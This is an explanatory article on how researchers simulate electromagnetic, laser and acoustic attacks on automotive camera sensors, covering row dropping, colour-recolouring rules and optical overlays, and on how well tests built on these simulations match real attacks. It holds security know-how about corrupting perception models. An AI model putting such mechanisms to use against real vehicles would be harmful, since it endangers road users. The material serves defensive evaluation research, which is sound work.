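# Simulated sensor attacks on driving cameras: how the images are made, how closely they match real attacks, and what tests built on them show

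## How a camera forms an image, and where an attack can enter

A simulated sensor attack is an ordinary image that researchers have altered in software to look as if someone had interfered with the camera during the recording. The interference they imitate acts on the physical sensor or its wiring, so the recorded data are wrong before any program reads them. These attacks matter to driving researchers because automated vehicles pass camera images to a perception model, a trained program that marks other vehicles, people and drivable road. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, describe the usual arrangement, in which perception interprets the sensor data, planning works out a path from that interpretation, and control turns the path into commands for the wheels. An error in perception can reach control, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey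 of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, stress that success against one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system.

Ordinary computer security offers little help here. Cryptography can protect data sent between digital devices, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that nothing can authenticate the measurement itself. If the sensor registers light that did not come from the scene, encrypting its output does not correct the error.

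### From light to a detected object

Light passes through the lens and falls on the image sensor, a grid of photodiodes with one for each pixel. During the exposure, each photodiode builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. Photodiodes measure brightness but not colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with small colour filters, most often in the Bayer pattern, which repeats a two-by-two block of one red, one blue and two green filters. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *GlitchHiker*, a study of electromagnetic attacks on cameras, attribute the extra green to the human eye's greater sensitivity to green light. In a typical layout, one row runs blue, green, blue, green and the next runs green, red, green, red. This alternation matters for the electromagnetic attacks described below, because if a row ends up one place too high, the software will assign it the wrong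 colours.

Most consumer cameras use CMOS sensors, usually with a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row. A global shutter exposes all rows at once. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) explain in *They See Me Rollin'* that a CMOS sensor needs extra memory circuits to do this, which removes its price advantage. With a rolling shutter, fast-moving objects appear slanted, and lamps that flicker too quickly for the eye to see leave bright horizontal bars, because each flash reaches only the rows collecting light at that moment.

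After exposure, converters turn each photodiode's charge into a number, and the sensor sends these numbers down a cable or circuit-board track, one packet per row. The numbers form the raw image, which has one colour value per pixel. The image signal processor (ISP) is at the receiving end. Many sensors also have a few permanently covered pixels whose output should be zero but is not, mostly because of heat. The processing unit uses these pixels to correct the baseline of all the others (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*).

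Demosaicing then fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from its neighbours. If a pixel under a red filter has four nearest green neighbours that read 90, 100, 110 and 100, the simplest method averages them and gives the pixel a green value of 100. Better algorithms also use edges and the other colour channels, but all of them rely on knowing which filter sat over which pixel. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects directly in raw images, the ISP conventionally goes on to remove noise, balance the colours for the lighting, convert them to a standard colour space, adjust the brightness curve and compress the result. Details differ between manufacturers, who mostly keep them secret. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) notes that many ISP operations put the look of the picture ahead of performance in machine vision. The stage that removes noise does not also remove an attack,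 according to earlier experiments that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*.

The finished picture goes to the perception model. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score, while a segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel, such as drivable or not drivable. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) write the whole process as C(R(I)), where I is the raw image, R is the reconstruction step and C is the computer vision algorithm. A real attack on the transmission replaces I with a corrupted raw image I′. A simulator is meant to approximate I′ without the attack.

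### Where each kind of attack enters

An attacker's light can enter a camera through the lens, as light from the scene does. Köhler and colleagues pointed a rapidly switched laser at seven CMOS cameras, and each pulse brightened only a band of rows because of the rolling shutter. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used the same property to lay a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the image, which can make a recognition model mistake red for green or green for red. Projected patterns can also exploit lens flare, ghost reflections and the camera's automatic exposure. Man, Li and Gerdes (2023) used these effects to create spurious objects in *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen would exclude visible light from their category of signal injection because a camera is supposed to measure it, but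 surveys of driving attacks tend to include it.

An electromagnetic signal injection attack (ESIA) can reach a camera without passing through the lens, because any cable or metal track picks up some radio energy, as an antenna does. The unwanted voltage adds to the signal that carries the image, and if it is strong enough, the receiver reads a 1 as a 0. Jiang and colleagues located the weak spot by holding a probe over three points of a camera system in turn while shielding the other two. Image faults appeared only when the probe was over the transmission line. The receiver in their test system discarded damaged rows, later rows moved up to fill the gaps, and demosaicing then produced horizontal bands of false colour, often purple. The other common sign of an ESIA is individual noisy pixels. Compatibility rules already require manufacturers to test most electronic devices against stray interference,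 but Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, reviewed over 80 publications and concluded that such devices remain vulnerable to interference designed to attack them.

Radio waves may also enter a camera by routes other than the wiring. In the rainbow experiments, Zhang and colleagues produced translucent red, green and blue bands without losing any packets. They think it highly likely that the signal acted directly on the sensor's pixels, before their output was converted to numbers, but they have not established the mechanism. A simulator that only deletes rows cannot reproduce these bands. Attackers have controlled individual pixels on older CCD sensors closely enough to inject patterns of their choice, while attacks on CMOS sensors usually cause cruder damage in the form of stripes.

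Sound takes the most indirect route, through the image stabiliser that some cameras have. A motion sensor in the stabiliser registers shaking, and the camera compensates for it. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues showed that suitable sound can falsify the sensor's output. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) imitates this effect in software to test models that follow objects from frame to frame.

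Two better-known kinds of attack lie outside this group. In a digital attack, the attacker already has access to the image file and can change any pixel by any amount, often too little for a person to notice. In a sticker or patch attack, the attacker puts a printed pattern on a road sign or a vehicle, and the camera accurately records the misleading object. A digital attack needs no simulator because the attacker changes the pixels directly. Simulating a sticker attack requires rendering an object in a scene, with its distance, angle and lighting. Simulating a sensor-level attack requires a model of how the camera itself goes wrong, and that model also limits which images are possible.

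### Why recordings of real attacks are scarce

To record an ESIA, researchers need equipment that generates and amplifies the signal, a camera that gives access to its raw data (many do not), and a place where they can run both safely and legally. Radio rules apply even in a laboratory. In the 2026 detection study, Zhang and colleagues could not test long distances because of local emission limits and their amplifier's limited power.

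The collections are therefore small. For *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues obtained ethics approval and set up on a bridge over a road where gates kept the traffic slow. They took 94 pairs of photographs, each pair in quick succession, with the signal on for one and off for the other. The rainbow study covers 93 scenes, and the 2026 detection study includes 90 annotated street images. Many of the "real" recordings are only partly real. In the rainbow study and *GlitchHiker*, the attack was real, but the camera was filming street scenes on a monitor. The papers also differ on whether any images are public. Zhang and colleagues write in the simulation paper that no open dataset of ESIA images is available, whereas the bridge study describes the *GlitchHiker* images as public.

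In the simulation paper, setting the signal and taking the photograph took an average of 96 seconds per attacked image. On an Apple M1 computer, the simulation made one from an existing raw image in 0.49 seconds, about 196 times faster. For 10,000 images, the number that Liao and colleagues used in their driving tests, the manual method would take roughly eleven days of uninterrupted work and the simulation about 82 minutes. The manual method would probably take even longer in practice, since the time per image does not include building the apparatus or getting permission to use it.

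### Three questions to ask of any simulator

Fast simulation is of little use if the images are wrong, and they can be wrong in different ways. Image fidelity is how closely a simulated attack image resembles a real attack image of the same scene. Effect fidelity is how closely a perception model's errors on simulated images match its errors on real ones. Physical plausibility is whether a real attacker could produce the simulated interference.

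A simulation that does well on one of these may do badly on another. For example, a simulator might draw a laser band with the right colour, height and softness, but always place it across the rows that contain a pedestrian. The image may be indistinguishable from a real recording in which the band happened to land there, and a detector may well lose the pedestrian in both. But the attacker whom Köhler and colleagues assume cannot see the camera's output or synchronise the laser with its shutter, so the band lands at a random vertical position. A test built on such images would overstate the attack's usual strength. (Yan and colleagues did get a stripe onto a traffic light after searching for effective laser settings, so how realistic such placement is also depends on how much knowledge and control the attacker is assumed to have.) Conversely, a purple strip in slightly the wrong shade has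 poor image fidelity, yet a detector might miss exactly the same cars behind it as behind a real one.

Plausibility gets the least attention of the three, at least for ESIA. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator reproduces an attack's effects on the image, and that they have no rule for predicting the number and position of lost rows from the power or frequency of a radio signal.

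### The scores and the two main datasets

The usual measure of image fidelity is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and gives 1 for identical images. In the simulation study, consecutive raw images of the same monitor, with no attack, scored about 0.9, so 0.9 is close to the best score a simulator could get in that setup.

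Effect fidelity depends on scoring the perception model, and that scoring starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. If the box were 40 pixels off, the IoU would be 3,000 / 7,000, or about 0.43.

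For the score mAP50, a box is correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5, so the first of these boxes passes and the second fails. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for each category of object, and mAP50 is the mean of those numbers over all categories, from 0 to 1. The stricter mAP75 requires an IoU of at least 0.75, and mAP50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

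Jiang and colleagues sort errors into hiding (a real object disappears), creating (a false one appears) and altering (one object passes for another), because a fall in mAP50 does not show which kind occurred. A hidden motorcycle and an imaginary one can lower mAP50 by the same amount, though they are very different events for a driver. Many studies also report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images in which at least one such error occurs.

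Studies of these attacks often use two public image collections, BDD100K and COCO. BDD100K contains driving images annotated for traffic objects and drivable area. Liao and colleagues drew their 10,000 test images from it and grouped them by weather, time of day and type of road. COCO is a general collection of everyday photographs, and many detectors are trained on it before being adapted to traffic. Zhang and colleagues displayed 100 COCO pictures on a monitor and photographed them under attack, and Liao and colleagues checked their own simulator against the same set. Both teams therefore compared their simulated colour strips with real ones on everyday photographs, not on road scenes.

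## Simulating electromagnetic interference by dropping rows of pixels

The colour strips in both comparisons begin when the camera's receiver drops rows of pixels. Jiang and colleagues traced the cause on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, with a camera module attached. The cable between them carries each bit as a voltage difference between two wires, so interference that reaches both wires equally cancels out. The injected signal reached them unequally, so it did not fully cancel and corrupted some of the data. The receiver throws away any row with errors it cannot repair and writes the next intact row in its place, which shifts the rest of the image up. The engineers who wrote the Raspberry Pi's driver confirmed this behaviour. Raw files recorded during attacks were also too short, in one case 380,928 bytes instead of 384,000.

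The shift spoils the colours because blue-green rows alternate with green-red rows in the Bayer pattern. After the receiver loses one row, the processor treats each blue-green row below it as green-red, reading blue values as green and green values as red. It also treats each green-red row as blue-green, reading green as blue and red as green. The error continues down the image until the receiver loses a second row. The rows below that have moved up by two places, so the processor reads their colours correctly again, and the stretch between the two losses is the colour strip. If the receiver loses several adjacent rows together, the effect depends on whether their number is odd or even. Losing eleven starts or ends a strip, while losing ten moves the rest of the picture up by ten rows without changing its colours.

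The frame is now too short, but the finished pictures are always full size. The receiver does not clear its memory between frames, so the bottom rows of the previous frame fill the gap. If the interference also destroys the packet that marks the end of the frame, the receiver keeps writing and fills the gap with the top of the next frame instead. When only a few rows are missing, neither kind of filler is noticeable.

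Jiang and colleagues produced strips on all eight cameras they tested, including two dashboard cameras and a phone, but they confirmed how lost rows are handled only on the Raspberry Pi. The later simulation study also connected its sensors to a Raspberry Pi. A receiver that left a blank row in place of each lost row would keep the colours right and show only a thin dark line. The strips on the other seven cameras suggest that receivers commonly close the gap instead, though none of the eight was the built-in camera of an automated vehicle.

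### Deleting rows in software

Zhang and colleagues turned this mechanism into a short procedure. Given a raw image and a list of rows to drop, the program deletes those rows, adds the same number at the bottom to restore the height, and demosaics the result. It deletes from the bottom up, because removing a row renumbers every row below it. For the padding, they suggest copying the top rows of the same image as a stand-in for the next frame. According to Jiang and colleagues, the filler is more often the bottom of the previous frame. In a road scene, the first method would put a strip of sky along the lower edge, while the second would put a strip of road there. The false purple colour arises when an ordinary demosaicing algorithm processes the misplaced values, so the program doesn't have to add it.

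Because each deletion moves later rows up, the strips do not lie exactly at the row numbers on the list. If xᵢ is the number of a lost row, with i counting the losses from zero, the matching edge of a strip lies at

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − 2⌊(i + 1)/2⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Even values of i give the first row of a strip, and odd values give the last.

Suppose the receiver loses rows 100, 160, 300 and 380. The first strip of false colours starts with row 101, which moves up one place to 100, and ends with row 159, which moves up to 158. The second strip starts with row 301 and ends with row 379. Three lost rows lie above them, so they move up to 298 and 376. The formula gives the same four positions: 100 − 0, 160 − 2, 300 − 2 and 380 − 4. The strips are 59 and 79 rows high, and everything below the second one is four rows too high. If the number of lost rows is odd, the last strip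 runs to the bottom of the image. Zhang and colleagues leave out losses of two consecutive rows, which produce no strip.

They also use the formula in reverse, to copy a particular real attack. Because the camera does not report which rows it lost, they subtract a clean raw image from an attacked one of the same scene. The two images nearly match except inside the strips, where they differ strongly because green values in one line up with red or blue values in the other. An edge-detection program finds the borders of the strips, and adding back 2⌊(i + 1)/2⌋ recovers the original row numbers. This method requires a still scene and a clean picture of it. For an ordinary driving image with no attack to copy, the researcher has to choose the rows.

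The upward shift also complicates scoring. When Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on simulated images, they moved each annotated box up by the number of rows lost above its centre and shortened it by the number lost inside it. Without this correction, scores for small objects would fall most. If four rows disappear above a car that is 50 pixels high, a box drawn perfectly around the car in the attacked image has an IoU of 46/54, or 0.85, with the original label. For a distant car 10 pixels high, the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43, so the perfect box fails the mAP50 threshold. At the strongest of the study's three attack levels, the real attacks produced 15 strips on average, which implies about 30 lost rows. Scoring with corrected labels tests whether the detector can recognise what is in the picture. Leaving the labels uncorrected also counts the displacement as an error, which may be reasonable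 if the vehicle uses the box to judge where the car is.

### Three rules on one grey patch

Row dropping needs raw data, which most image collections do not include. Two other published simulators recolour finished images instead. Applying the methods to a neutral grey patch, with a finished value of 120 in red, green and blue, shows how much they differ. None of the papers makes this comparison, so the arithmetic here is new, and the sensor values are invented for illustration.

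Dropping a row can turn a grey patch purple. Raw green values are usually the highest, so the ISP's white balance compensates by multiplying each colour by a gain. If the sensor records the patch as 60 in red, 120 in green and 80 in blue, gains of 2, 1 and 1.5 turn it into (120, 120, 120). After a row is dropped, the positions labelled red and blue hold green values of 120, while those labelled green hold 60 in one row and 80 in the next, or about 70 after demosaicing. The ISP then applies the red and blue gains to green light, which turns (120, 70, 120) into about (240, 70, 180), a strong purple.

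This also resolves an apparent contradiction in Jiang and colleagues' paper. They attribute the purple to the higher green values, but on their colour chart the swap turns green into purple and red into green while leaving the greys unchanged. They explain this by saying that a grey has the same value in all three channels. That is true of the finished picture, but the raw values of a grey surface generally differ.

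Liao and colleagues start from the finished picture. In the rows that will form a strip, their channel-replacement rule treats each two-by-two block as one red, two green and one blue value. In the upper row, green from the row below replaces red, and blue from the row below replaces green. In the lower row, red replaces green and green replaces blue. Demosaicing then rebuilds the picture. Every value in the grey patch is 120, so the replacements leave it grey.

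The rule works on coloured surfaces. It turns a green of (60, 120, 80) into a purple of (120, 70, 120), and a red of (200, 40, 40) into a green of (40, 120, 40), much as on the colour chart. But concrete, asphalt, white vans and overcast skies fill much of a typical road scene, and they are all close to neutral in a finished photograph. The rule as the paper describes it would barely tint them, while row dropping would turn them purple.

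*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots whose models turn images and instructions into movements, uses a fixed colour rule. Inside a strip, red and blue both become 2.5 times the old green value, and green becomes the average of the old red and blue, minus 50. The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. The grey patch becomes (255, 70, 255), and a slightly lighter grey of 128 becomes (255, 78, 255). This rule reliably gives neutral surfaces the purple that channel replacement fails to produce, but it makes them brighter and pinker than row dropping does in the example.

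The fixed rule also destroys detail. Any green value of 102 or more pushes both red and blue to their maximum, so across a bright wall only the green channel still varies. In dark areas, where red and blue average less than 50, the new green is zero. These thresholds are the same in any lighting. Row dropping can saturate a channel too, but its threshold depends on the camera's gains, which normally change with the lighting.

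| Method | Starts from | Grey (120, 120, 120) becomes | Scene moves up | Colour in the strip depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row drop | raw values | about (240, 70, 180) | yes, one row per loss | scene, sensor and gains |
| Channel replacement | finished RGB | (120, 120, 120) | no | scene only |
| Fixed colour rule | finished RGB | (255, 70, 255) | no | scene and fixed constants |

Neither recolouring rule deletes rows, so objects stay in place and the original labels remain valid, but the images lack the displacement that accompanies a real strip. Liao and colleagues choose which rows to affect, while Lu and colleagues space the strips evenly, with settings of 8, 12 and 16 for weak, medium and strong attacks.

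Unlike *Phantom Menace* and the driving study, *Out of Sight, Out of Track* searches for the most harmful strips. It does this by following gradients, which indicate how a small change in each setting would alter the tracking model's errors. Deleting rows gives no usable gradient because row numbers are whole numbers. Instead of deleting rows, the simulator gives each strip an adjustable starting row and height, and blends corrupted colours into the original frame within those limits. The resulting strips are worst cases, chosen with full knowledge of the frame and the model, which a real attacker would rarely have. Jiang and colleagues could control the position, height and number of strips by timing the interference to the camera's frames, but they list access to the camera's pictures as one of the unsolved problems in targeting a particular object.

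### From finished photographs back to raw values

Deleting a row from an ordinary photograph only moves the lower part up, because every pixel already has all three colours. To produce a colour strip, the researcher first has to reverse the ISP's processing so that each pixel has one colour again. Zhang and colleagues did this for their tests on public image collections with CycleISP, a conversion tool published in 2020. They cite an SSIM above 0.99 between the original photographs and versions converted to raw form and back.

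That score shows that the round trip preserves the photograph, but the raw values in the middle may still differ from those the camera recorded, because different raw values can produce the same picture. The grey patch could also have come from a sensor that recorded (100, 120, 100), with gains of 1.2 for red and blue. The finished patch would again be (120, 120, 120), and the round trip would again be perfect. But losing a row would now turn the patch a dull mauve, (144, 100, 144), instead of a strong purple. The conversion therefore has to assume how some camera balanced its colours, and the colours of the simulated strips depend on that assumption.

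The conversion also cannot recover information lost in the ISP. Where an overexposed sky has reached 255 in all three channels, the photograph no longer shows how much light each pixel received. Compression has also removed fine detail.

The simulation also treats each photograph as if it had come straight off a sensor of the same size, so it exaggerates how far lost rows shift the content of a picture that was shrunk before publication. The sensor that Jiang and colleagues used for most of their analysis has up to 1,944 rows. If someone shrinks a picture of that height to 480 rows, each remaining row corresponds to about four sensor rows. Losing four rows on the sensor would then shift the small picture's content by about one pixel, but deleting four rows from the small picture shifts it by four.

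### What row dropping leaves out

Researchers choose which rows to drop themselves, because there is not yet a rule for deriving the lost rows from the signal. Zhang and colleagues observed that stronger interference generally removes more rows, and that the strips' positions depend on which packets the interference happens to hit. They placed between 1 and 20 strips at random in their tests on public images. When Jiang and colleagues injected several strips, they repeated the interference at a constant interval, which spaced the strips evenly. Both patterns are physically possible, but they represent different attackers. A label such as "severe" in a simulated dataset describes the number of strips rather than the signal strength.

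The simulated ISP is also much simpler than a real one. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on one published demosaicing algorithm, AHD, and did not try to reproduce the variety of white balance, noise removal and compression in commercial cameras. Jiang and colleagues' emulator uses a different demosaicing method and adds grey-world white balance, which sets the gains so that red, green and blue have the same average over the image. In the examples they show, the detector gave the same result on the simulated and real attack images. But the colours sometimes differed, because a real camera keeps adjusting its exposure and sensitivity, and they found the detector sensitive to such differences.

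White balance can also change colours outside the strips. If the grey patch with raw values (60, 120, 80) fills the whole frame and strips cover half of it, the averages are 90 for red, 95 for green and 100 for blue. A camera that recalculated its grey-world gains from this frame would multiply red by about 1.06 and blue by 0.95. The strips would become a muted purple, about (127, 70, 114), and the undamaged half would become green, about (63, 120, 76). A program that recolours only the strips cannot produce this effect, and row dropping produces it only if the simulated ISP recalculates its gains after the rows are dropped.

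Row dropping treats every row as either intact or lost. In their 2026 detection study, Zhang and colleagues also saw bright or coloured specks in parts of the image that should have been dark, which deleting rows cannot produce. They point out that a rolling-shutter sensor can still be exposing one row while it sends the previous one, so a single burst of interference may disturb both.

When the interference lasts longer and many rows disappear, the join between two frames becomes visible. In Jiang and colleagues' trials, this made people vanish from a face detector's results and also made people reappear. Lu and colleagues simulate this frame truncation separately from the colour strips. Their program removes a block of rows, closes the gap and repeats the bottom of the same picture underneath. At the medium setting, the block is a fifth of the image's height, so in a 480-row picture, rows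 96 to 191 disappear and the lowest 96 appear twice. This resembles the case in which old rows remain in memory, except that the repeated rows come from the current frame instead of the previous one. This makes little difference for a stationary camera, but on a moving car the two frames would not match.

### Interference that changes pixel values

Dropping rows does not model the rainbow artefacts that Zhang and colleagues reported in July 2025, because the camera loses no rows when they appear. The spacing of the bands changed with the modulation of the injected signal, which suggests that the signal interacts with the sensor's readout. Without a known mechanism, a simulator could copy recorded bands but could not predict how they would look on another camera.

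Results for colour strips may not carry over to these bands. In the *GlitchHiker* tests, Faster R-CNN was the most fragile of four detectors, with at least one error in 98.5 per cent of attacked images. Under the rainbow bands, a version of Faster R-CNN held up best of six detectors. Its mAP50 fell from 0.832 to 0.793, while that of a small YOLO model fell from 0.775 to 0.632. The two studies used different images, model versions and measures, so they don't prove that the ranking reverses, but they give a reason not to treat robustness to purple strips as robustness to electromagnetic interference in general. Most of the damage to the YOLO models came from missed objects. For one of them, YOLOv8n, precision rose under attack from 0.736 to 0.810, while recall fell from 0.750 to 0.555.

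The finer control that attackers have over CCD sensors comes from the sensors' design. CCDs move the charge from all their pixels along a shared path to one measuring circuit, whereas a CMOS sensor measures the charge within each pixel. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2022), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, describe a pixel's brightness under attack as

Y = α(Cₗ + Cₘ)

where Cₗ is the charge from real light, Cₘ is the charge that the attacker induces, and α is the camera's amplification. In this model, the attacker can only brighten a pixel, and cannot brighten one that is already at its maximum. The attacker also cannot synchronise with the readout, so the injected pattern lands in an unpredictable place and its colours vary.

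*GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) went further by controlling the signal's phase as well as its strength. The attack could both darken and brighten pixels, choose their colour, and inject recognisable pictures in normal light. It worked on 15 commercial CCD cameras. In 60 dark scenes, three detectors found the injected cars in 96.7 to 100 per cent of cases and the injected people every time.

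These results matter less for driving than their success rates suggest. Köhler and colleagues note that CMOS sensors have almost entirely replaced CCDs in consumer devices, among which they include autonomous vehicles. The two CMOS cameras they tested showed no comparable effect, and Ren and colleagues saw none in CMOS cameras either. Interference has since altered colours on a CMOS sensor without destroying rows, but only in broad rainbow bands. A simulated image containing a complete false car is therefore physically plausible as an electromagnetic attack on a CCD camera but, on present evidence, not on a modern vehicle's CMOS camera. Simulating either the rainbow bands or the CCD patterns requires altering the pixel values themselves, usually by adding a pattern to a clean image, as researchers also do to simulate laser light.

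## Simulating laser and projected light from recorded patterns and optical models

Adding a pattern to a clean image has a better physical basis for light than for radio interference, because light from the attacker and light from the scene fall on the same photodiodes and the charges add up. But this happens before the camera adjusts brightness and colour, and researchers working from driving footage usually have only the adjusted image.

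### Which rows a pulse of light reaches

In a rolling-shutter sensor, the delay between the start of one row's exposure and the next, called the row interval, is usually much shorter than the exposure itself. Many neighbouring rows are therefore collecting light when a laser pulse arrives, and the pulse brightens all of them, forming a band. A longer pulse makes the band wider because more rows begin their exposure while the laser is on.

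The height of the band therefore depends on both the exposure and the pulse. Köhler and colleagues write t_exp for the exposure time, t_on for the time the laser is on, and Δt for the row interval. The number of affected rows then lies between

N_min = ⌈t_exp/Δt⌉ + ⌈t_on/Δt⌉ − 2

N_max = ⌈t_exp/Δt⌉ + ⌈t_on/Δt⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. There is a range because the pulse may begin at any point between the starts of two rows.

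One of their cameras, a Logitech webcam, has a row interval of about 46.3 microseconds (µs). Suppose its exposure is 1 millisecond (ms) and the laser is on for 0.5 ms. Divided by the row interval, these times are 21.6 and 10.8, which round up to 22 and 11, so the pulse reaches between 31 and 33 rows. The paper's exact formula, which includes the moment when the pulse begins, narrows this to 32 or 33 rows. A quick estimate is the exposure plus the pulse, divided by the row interval, or 1,500/46.3 = 32.4.

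The band is brightest in the middle and fades towards its edges. In this example, about eleven rows in the middle receive the whole pulse, while about eleven on either side start their exposure too late or finish it too early to receive all of it. A simulator that draws an evenly bright bar with sharp edges would not reproduce this fading.

Köhler and colleagues tested the model on the webcam and on an Axis surveillance camera with a glass dome, both of which let the user set the exposure. They varied the exposure and the pulse length and counted the affected rows. The predictions were almost exact for the webcam and slightly off for the Axis. The researchers attribute the difference to rows that the Axis sensor scans but leaves out of the video. They had to estimate how many there were to calculate the row interval.

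The model is much less accurate when the exposure is unknown. In their main comparison, a wrong estimate could make the band more than four times larger than expected, and the error was worse for very short pulses. Suppose the attacker assumes the shortest exposure tested on the Axis, but the camera is using the longest. A 50 µs pulse then covers 57 rows instead of the expected 5, and a 400 µs pulse covers 76 instead of 24. Both bands are 52 rows too thick, which makes the thin one about eleven times its expected size and the thick one about three times. Researchers face the same problem when they add a band to footage with no recorded exposure times.

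### Laying recorded bands over video

To test object detectors, Köhler and colleagues recorded real bands with the Axis camera instead of drawing them from the formula. They recorded in a closed space with little or no light, where the laser produced the only bright pixels. The pulse rate differed slightly from the frame rate, so the bands drifted through the picture and the recordings captured them at every height. A program then masked out the dark pixels (values of 10 or less on a scale from 0 to 255) and kept the rest as a pattern.

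The team laid these patterns over every tenth frame of 50 driving videos from BDD100K and 25 surveillance videos from VIRAT. They picked patterns at random for each combination of pulse rate, pulse length and exposure, which produced about 7 million corrupted frames. Random selection fits the attacker they assume, who cannot control where a band lands. The exposures ranged from 32 µs, roughly what the camera would set automatically on a sunny day, to 200 µs, roughly what it would set on a cloudy day.

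They ran two detectors on the results, Faster R-CNN and the faster but less accurate SSD (Single Shot Detector). An object counted as hidden if the detector drew a box around it in the clean frame and no box in the corrupted frame overlapped that box with an IoU above 0.5. The baseline is the detector's own output on the clean frame, not human annotations, so a false detection removed by the light counts as a hidden object, and a real pedestrian the detector missed in the clean frame isn't counted.

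The bands hid 51 per cent of objects from Faster R-CNN and 82 per cent from SSD at the highest pulse rate (30 pulses per frame) and the longest exposure. With the longest pulses at that rate, these figures rose to as much as 65 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 90 per cent for SSD.

The paper's abstract gives a different headline figure, a maximum of 75 per cent of objects lost, and the conclusion attributes it to SSD alone. In the detailed results, however, SSD lost up to 90 per cent and Faster R-CNN never lost more than 65. Averaging the two detectors gives 66.5 and 77.5 per cent, not 75. Köhler and colleagues do not explain where the 75 comes from, so the figures for each detector are safer to quote. Those figures pool the driving and surveillance videos, so they are not rates for road scenes alone.

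Higher pulse rates hid more objects, especially small ones, even though the laser was on for the same total time per frame. Köhler and colleagues attribute this to the narrower bands. Some of the increase may instead come from the laser reaching more rows, because in the timing model each pulse marks rows for its own duration plus one exposure. If the laser is on for 40 per cent of the time and the exposure is 200 µs, one long pulse per frame reaches about 40.5 per cent of the rows, while 30 short pulses reach 55 per cent.

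These results are from 2021, on detectors that were already well established then, so they cannot be read as failure rates for current driving systems. The physical evidence is also more limited than the number of frames suggests. The team pointed the laser at several cameras filming printed images, and the pictures show errors by both detectors, but these are illustrations, with no measured rate to compare with the 51 to 90 per cent from the overlays. The same overlay method also supplied the training images for an attack detector and the corrupted frames for a test of a simulated car.

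### What a band recorded in the dark leaves out

Cameras apply a curve to finished pictures that gives dark tones more of the 256 available values. A common approximation raises the amount of light to the power 1/2.2. Pixel values are therefore not proportional to light, and adding them is different from adding light. Suppose a scene pixel and a laser pixel, recorded separately, both have a value of 120. Adding the values gives 240, and pasting the laser pixel over the scene gives 120. If the same two amounts of light reached the sensor together, the pixel value would be about 164.

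Saturation makes the difference worse in bright areas. A scene pixel of 200 and a laser pixel of 120 add up to 320, which a program has to cut to 255, while the combined light would give about 227. Adding pixel values can therefore erase detail that a camera would have kept. If the laser saturated the sensor during the recording, the simulated light can instead be too weak, because the pattern contains 255 however strong the light was and the simulation cannot recover the excess.

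The pattern's exposure must also match the scene's. Köhler and colleagues limited their evaluation to reasonably bright outdoor conditions because cameras expose for much longer in dim light, which makes thin bands impossible. With an exposure of 10 ms instead of 1 ms, the half-millisecond pulse in the webcam example would reach about 227 rows, nearly a third of a 720-row picture. Adding a thin daylight band to a night-time frame would therefore produce a physically implausible image.

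The exposure was fixed during the recordings. In traffic, a camera with automatic exposure may shorten its exposure in response to the laser, which would darken the scene and narrow the bands. An overlay does not reproduce this darkening.

That omission affects another of the paper's findings. Using the same overlays, Köhler and colleagues tested whether a sudden change between consecutive frames, measured with SSIM and other metrics, would reveal the attack. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SSIM scored 0.99 at separating ordinary driving from a continuous laser that blinds the camera, but only 0.61 for one setting of the pulsed laser. A real camera's exposure might also react to the pulses, which would make the change easier to detect than in the overlays.

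The camera's optics are another source of error. Widening the laser's angle weakened the disturbance on the webcam but strengthened it on the Axis, whose dome bends light towards the lens. All the overlay patterns were recorded with the Axis at one distance and one angle, so the driving frames show glare shaped by a surveillance camera's dome. A dashboard camera behind a windscreen, with a different lens or focus, would probably spread the light differently.

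### Calculating the stripes from two photographs

*Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which a coloured lamp lights an object rather than shining into the lens. The lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, but a rolling-shutter camera records the flicker as stripes across the picture. Sayles and colleagues calculate these stripes from a model of how the image forms.

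The model needs two photographs of the scene, one in ordinary light (A) and one with the lamp also on at full strength (F). For each row, the program works out g, the average strength of the lamp during that row's exposure, from 0 for off to 1 for full. A pixel in that row then has the value

[A^2.2 + g(F^2.2 − A^2.2)]^(1/2.2)

The inner powers convert the pixel values back to amounts of light, and the outer power converts the mixture back to a pixel value. If a pixel is 85 without the lamp and 160 with it, and the row receives half the lamp's light, the result is 129. Averaging the pixel values directly would give 122.5. Because the stripe comes from photographs of the object itself, it shows the scene's own colours and textures, which a pattern recorded in the dark cannot show.

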